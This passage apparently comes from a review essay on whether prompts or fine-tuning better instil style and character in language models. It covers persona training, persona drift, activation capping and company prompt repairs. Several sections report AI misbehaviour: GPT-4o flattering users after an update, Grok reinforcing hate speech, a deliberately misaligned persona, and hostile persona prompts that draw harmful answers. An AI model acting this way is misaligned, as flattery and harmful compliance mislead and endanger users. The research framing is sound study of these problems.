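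On blogs, the classifier accepted 10% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts without samples and 21% with them. Its accuracy on human-written blogs was 91%, so the samples closed only a small part of the gap. On emails, acceptance rose from 86% to 96%. The high email score without samples suggests that the classifier partly recognised topic and format, which makes the email result less impressive.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, another classifier included the right person among its top five guesses 69% of the time with random samples and 36% with samples on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection shows too little of the person's stylistic range.

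Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models up to twenty excerpts per author, and performance peaked at five. They suspect that further excerpts added little new information about style or made the prompt too long for the models to use well. Their tasks involved very short texts (paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets), so the best number may be higher for literary prose or larger models.

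### Explaining the model's own mistakes

A prompt can also include examples of what the model gets wrong. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, build such a prompt in four steps:

1. The prompt starts with a few of the user's own texts.
2. The model attempts a writing task that the user has already completed.
3. The model compares its attempt with the user's text and explains how the styles differ.
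4. Unless the attempt is already close enough, the program adds it to the prompt as a bad example, together with the explanation, and moves on to the next task.

They tested this on ten students and ten journalists, with seven texts from each person to learn from. GPT-4o judged which of two texts was closer to the person's style. It was about 97% accurate on genuine texts by these people, partly because the researchers had selected people whose style it recognised best. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the text produced with each kind of prompt to be closer to the student's style than their real emails and essays. A score of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference.

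| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Automatically optimised instructions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Examples | 21.0% | 43.5% |
| Examples and failed attempts | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Examples, failed attempts and explanations | 31.0% | 54.5% |

The optimised instructions come closest to a pure description of style. They contained sensible advice, such as to use rhetorical devices and simple sentences, but never won a comparison. An experienced editor might have written better instructions, but the examples did far better than these.

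Explanations, which are also descriptions, accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over plain examples. Descriptions therefore seem to work much better when they point out a particular mistake next to the text the model should have written. Comparing the two texts shows how simple a sentence should be, which the instruction "Use simple sentences" doesn't specify.

The finished prompts were specific to the model that produced them. GPT-4o scored 18.3% with Claude's prompt, worse than with plain examples. However, swapping only the model that wrote the explanations made no clear difference. These results suggest that much of the benefit came from correcting each model's own habits. With the full method, GPT-4o used "additionally" and "therefore" less often than with plain examples, and "honestly" and "so why" more often.

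The same study included a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which scored 25.0% against the students' texts. This model is far smaller than the prompted ones, so its low score doesn't show that prompting is better than training.

### Personalisation without changing the weights

Zhang and colleagues' own method, WFT, tries to obtain the effect of fine-tuning by changing the model's token scores as it writes. At each position s in a sample of the author's writing, the program calculates an error:

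r_s = (the author's actual next token) − (the model's predicted probabilities)

If the model gave the author's word a 20% probability, for instance, the error is 0.8 for that word and slightly negative for the alternatives. Fine-tuning would use these errors to adjust the weights, which would then change the scores in new text. WFT estimates the change in scores directly, as

Δz_t = η Σ M_(t←s) r_s

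Δz_t is the change to the scores at position t in the new text, and η is the step size. M_(t←s) estimates how a correction at position s should carry over to position t. The program computes this estimate by running the model ten times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and measuring which scores rise and fall together.

The main measure was word overlap with the author's actual text. With Qwen3-8B, WFT averaged 0.335, fine-tuning 0.321 and prompting with five excerpts 0.271. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.287, 0.259 and 0.198. Two people also compared 50 pairs of outputs and, on average, judged WFT's output closer to the author's style than fine-tuning's in 31 of them. These results suggest that training's advantage over prompting doesn't depend on permanently changing the weights.

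WFT's lead over prompting seems to depend on how much of the author's writing it uses. With a quarter of the text, its average on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.288, and most of that lead disappeared. Word overlap reflects content as well as style, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on long texts.

### Recording a demonstration

Some objectives concern how to carry out a task. A person may know how they like to plan a trip but find it tedious to write down every step. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser tool that records someone doing a task once. The tool divides the recording into subtasks, shows them in a diagram that the user can edit, and assigns an AI agent to each subtask. The user can then adapt the procedure with a short instruction, such as asking it to research a different phone.

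Twelve people each did three tasks, using a different method for each. On the first attempt, a recorded demonstration gave a satisfactory result in 9 of 12 cases, a written prompt in 7, and a diagram the participant built by hand in 10.

On the easiest task, writing a social media post, demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 4 cases and prompts in 1 of 4. On the two harder tasks, demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 8 cases and prompts in 6 of 8. Demonstrations therefore did better only on the easiest task, whereas Li and colleagues conclude that they become more useful as tasks get harder. There are too few cases to establish either pattern. The case for demonstrations on harder tasks rests on participants' ratings of the overall experience, which averaged 6.1 out of 7 for demonstrations and 4.0 for prompting.

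The tool also turns the demonstration into language, because each agent works from a written description of its subtask. The user may not have to write the instructions, but a preference that the descriptions leave out may still be lost.

### Turning choices back into principles

A developer with a large set of human choices could try to extract principles from them to put in a prompt. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding a short list of principles, or constitution, with which a language model can reproduce people's choices between pairs of replies. A model proposes principles that would explain some of the choices. The method then groups similar principles, tests how well each one helps predict the choices, and keeps the best.

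In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on three sets of preferences about chatbot replies, using six language models and lists of up to 30 principles. With such a list, a model predicted 64.5% of new choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They then discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using cases where those principles had failed, which raised accuracy only to 65.5%.

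The remaining third partly reflects people disagreeing and sometimes choosing almost at random, so it overstates how much information was lost in writing the principles. Because all the methods in the main comparison worked from those principles, estimating the loss would require a model trained directly on the same choices, which is how the articulability gap is measured.

A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. If one principle favours a brief reply and another a thorough one, something else has to settle the conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that read the whole list with a majority vote among the principles, and the two agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with the improved principles. A model that reads the list can fill the gaps with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy doesn't come from the principles.

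Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time, while a single model gave the same answer on repeated runs 80.5% of the time. A developer who extracts principles with one model and uses them to prompt another can therefore expect some change in meaning.

### Does training convey style or remove habits?

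Fine-tuning may teach a model things about an author's writing that nobody can put into words. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest this is true of Marilynne Robinson, because they think her effects come from sentence-by-sentence choices of syntax that no prompt can specify. But fine-tuning may only suppress the clichés of a post-trained assistant, so that the model can use what it already knows about the author.

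There is good evidence that habits matter. An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted texts as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted texts that the detector rated as more obviously artificial, and this link mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. The human writers also produced better imitations from the same prompt, so it held enough information for a skilled writer to outdo these models. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the writers chose which authors to imitate and may have known those authors' books well.

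Clichés explain only a small part of the effect. Their frequency accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and trained readers' choices before fine-tuning, and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards. Clichés and two other measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter of the link. The rest may come from other habits that are harder to measure.

The general readers' choices are the best evidence that the model also learned something about each author. These readers didn't mind text that the detector could identify, so removing an assistant's habits should have mattered little to them. Yet the share who chose the AI text for style rose from 51% to 80%, a larger increase than for quality. Both groups also favoured the fine-tuned model more on style than on quality, as we would expect if it had learned more than how to write cleaner prose.

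A better test would be to fine-tune a model on other authors' books and then give it the target author's twenty excerpts. If it imitated the target author as well as a model trained on that author's books, the benefit of training would come mainly from removing the model's habits. Giving the excerpts to a base model would also be useful, but Chakrabarty and colleagues tested neither condition. Training probably both removes habits and teaches the author's style, and both require suitable text. A novelist's complete works provide millions of words in the desired style, but a developer who wants the right amount of humour in replies about cakes would first have to collect or write the examples.

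## If an objective can be described, does a prompt hold it as firmly as training?

A prompt seems to hold a describable objective less firmly than training does, at least when the objective is a character and the model is small. When users told models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to drop a persona, models prompted to adopt it often complied, while models trained to adopt it kept it more often. Prompted personas also fade over long conversations, including in a commercial model. But training doesn't fix a character completely, since a trained assistant's default character shifts in some conversations and a system prompt can often override it.

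### One description used in two ways

Character is a good test case because a developer can describe it once, then use the text either as a system prompt or as the source of training data. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did both. They wrote eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and (for safety research) misaligned, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all already instruction-tuned. Their training method has three stages:

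1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same requests without it. Preference training then teaches the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own.
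3. The small model, with the constitution in its system prompt, writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train it on this text without the constitution.

This resembles context distillation, but with a different model as the teacher and an extra stage of self-description. Nobody has to write or choose the replies.

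The training affected more than the traits in the constitutions. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge model guess from the reply which trait it had chosen. The trained models chose traits opposed to their persona less often, although the constitutions focus on desired behaviour. Training on the loving persona also made the three models' trait rankings much more similar, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

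### Requests to drop the persona

To test how firmly each method held a persona, Maiya and colleagues took 500 ordinary requests and added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" or a request for a neutral tone. They then used a classifier to try to identify the persona from each reply.

Prompted personas broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training gave the best average results across the models, and the self-description stage improved them further.

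The prompts could probably have been stronger. The system prompt told the model to express its traits and not to discuss them, but did not tell it to keep them if a user objected. It is also debatable whether the model should always have kept the persona. A user who wants a neutral tone is making a reasonable request, and a sarcastic assistant that ignores it is stubborn rather than well aligned. Another instruction was to respond in the way that "feels most like you", which a trained model can follow by staying in character. The test is therefore good evidence that training changes a model's default behaviour, but weaker evidence that a trained model does what the developer wants more reliably. For an objective such as honesty, though, a developer usually does want the behaviour to survive such requests.

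In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model took over when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the self-description stage, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. A trained model can therefore still shift from its character toward the style of earlier text in the conversation. This test didn't include prompted models.

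### A different failure from failing to describe

With a tacit objective, the prompt lacks information that the model needs. The descriptions of the prompted personas contained enough information for the models to express them, but stopped controlling the models' behaviour when a competing instruction arrived.

The two failures need different remedies. If a description is good enough, a model can use it to generate training data, as GLM 4.5 Air did here. For an objective that is hard to put into words, a developer needs examples or choices from people, like the votes on Reddit stories, because data generated from a description would omit whatever the description omits.

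Suppose an assistant is instructed to be candid and kind. Its first reply about a cake is both, but it turns to flattery when the baker argues. The instruction probably conveyed the objective but didn't keep the assistant following it.

Some of training's advantage over prompting may come from what it added to the constitutions, though. Training also passed on GLM 4.5 Air's interpretation of each constitution and details that the small model invented about itself.

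### Coherence and capability

A judge model compared pairs of replies for coherence, taking the intended persona into account. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's reply.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

On Gemma, the comparison between training and prompting has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. Maiya and colleagues thought that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less than the other two models did. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the preferred replies used in training, so it may have favoured text like its own. The large leads on Llama and Qwen would be more convincing if human judges agreed.

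Maiya and colleagues also conclude that training caused no notable loss of capability except with the misaligned persona, whose constitution encourages misleading advice, but their results only partly support this. They tested two benign personas, "loving" and "flourishing" (which puts the good of humanity first), on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 30 changes in score across the three models, 24 were smaller than four points. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one. With standard errors of about 1.2 points, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

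Qwen's score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, rose by more than ten points with both personas. A kinder character shouldn't make a model that much better at pronouns, so some of these changes may reflect how the model handles the test format. The benchmarks involved no extended writing or programming. Putting a persona in a prompt can also lower small models' accuracy, but the researchers didn't run the benchmarks on the prompted models, so the results can't show whether training reduces capability less than prompting with the same persona.

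### How prompted personas fade

A model can also lose its persona without anyone asking it to drop it, which researchers call persona drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models of 4 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers used system prompts to assign characters such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. They then generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut them off at ten points, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

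The models played their characters less and less faithfully, and their measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model with no persona. The change was larger when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character about itself. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the system prompt remained in the input throughout.

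*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, attention decay, in which the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, much as a short query does after a very long prompt. But the difference between interviews and practical tasks suggests that the content of the conversation matters too. In an interview, each new question gives the model a reason to play the character, and its earlier answers serve as examples.

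Fading was sometimes beneficial. At first, the models with personas answered more harmful requests than those without, but they refused more of these requests as the dialogue went on.

Drift can start well before 100 rounds, a length very few people reach with a chatbot. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Coding agents can also run far longer than ordinary chats. One session in the benchmark *ContextEcho* (2026) has 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps.

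### The trained character also drifts

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for similar drift in the character that post-training gives a model. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they averaged its activations while it played hundreds of roles, and subtracted this average from its average activations as an ordinary assistant. They used the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, to measure how assistant-like each reply was.

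Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. The assistants stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. The assistants seem to have been responding to particular kinds of message more than gradually losing their character over time.

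Hostile system prompts also overrode training. Models assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the questions. So although Maiya and colleagues' trained personas often persisted after a request to stop acting, a prompt that supplies a different character may be harder to resist. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

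Their remedy, activation capping, is a form of conditional steering. If v is the Assistant Axis with length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted position along it, the program replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − v · min( h · v − τ, 0 )

If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to an activation at position 3, bringing it up to 5, and leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. On Qwen and Llama, capping several layers cut harmful answers to the hostile personas by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new ones could be somewhat worse.

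The most direct way to test which method resists drift better would be to train a persona into one copy of a model, prompt another copy with the same description, and follow both through a long conversation. No study described here did this.

### System prompts as repairs

Companies often use a system prompt to correct a deployed assistant quickly, then change the model itself. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could already describe the objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to several changes combined, probably including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous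 model the next day.

The original system prompt, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, may have contributed. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the prompt had unintended effects.

A year later, OpenAI had to suppress a habit it had taught its models unintentionally. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Training had made the habit persist without the original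 prompt, an effect that is useful only when the trait is wanted.

xAI's chatbot Grok had problems with both its prompt and its underlying model in July 2025. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code change accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. A statement from Grok's account, quoted in another post by Willison (2025), blames lines about not fearing to offend people and matching the tone of a post. These lines led the chatbot to ignore its "core values" and reinforce hate speech in a thread. The newer Grok 4, meanwhile, searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt didn't tell it to. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, xAI added an instruction to reason independently and noted that "a fix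 to the underlying model is in the works".

Even a prompt change that looks harmless can have side effects. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding tool less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing revealed no problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line four days after release. It now tests every change to the tool's system prompt on each model.

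These statements are the companies' own accounts, and none includes how often the fault occurred before and after a prompt repair. They show that companies value prompts for speed and don't always rely on them as the lasting fix, but we can't tell from them how well the prompt repairs would have held.

### What researchers claim and regulators assume

The wider literature is divided on how reliable system prompts are. *Prompt Governance?* reviewed 287 papers and sorted their claims into eight goals, including alignment and stability. On alignment, some papers report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe output and lets a company adjust an assistant without retraining it. Others report that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values that users define. On stability, some find that a clear ranking of instructions keeps behaviour consistent, while others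 find that models break explicit rules, stop following them over several turns, or follow a lower-ranking instruction instead. The review didn't test these claims, so it doesn't establish how often prompts fail.

Governments have nevertheless begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how a model behaves. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies disclose the system prompt as one way to show ideological neutrality. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators of the most advanced models should receive a specification that includes the system prompt. The review warns of a "false sense of control" if officials read the instructions without testing what the model does. It also notes that the EU code doesn't require companies to record prompt versions or repeat an evaluation when the prompt changes. Anthropic's word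 limit lasted only four days, so an evaluator could easily receive a prompt that was no longer in use.
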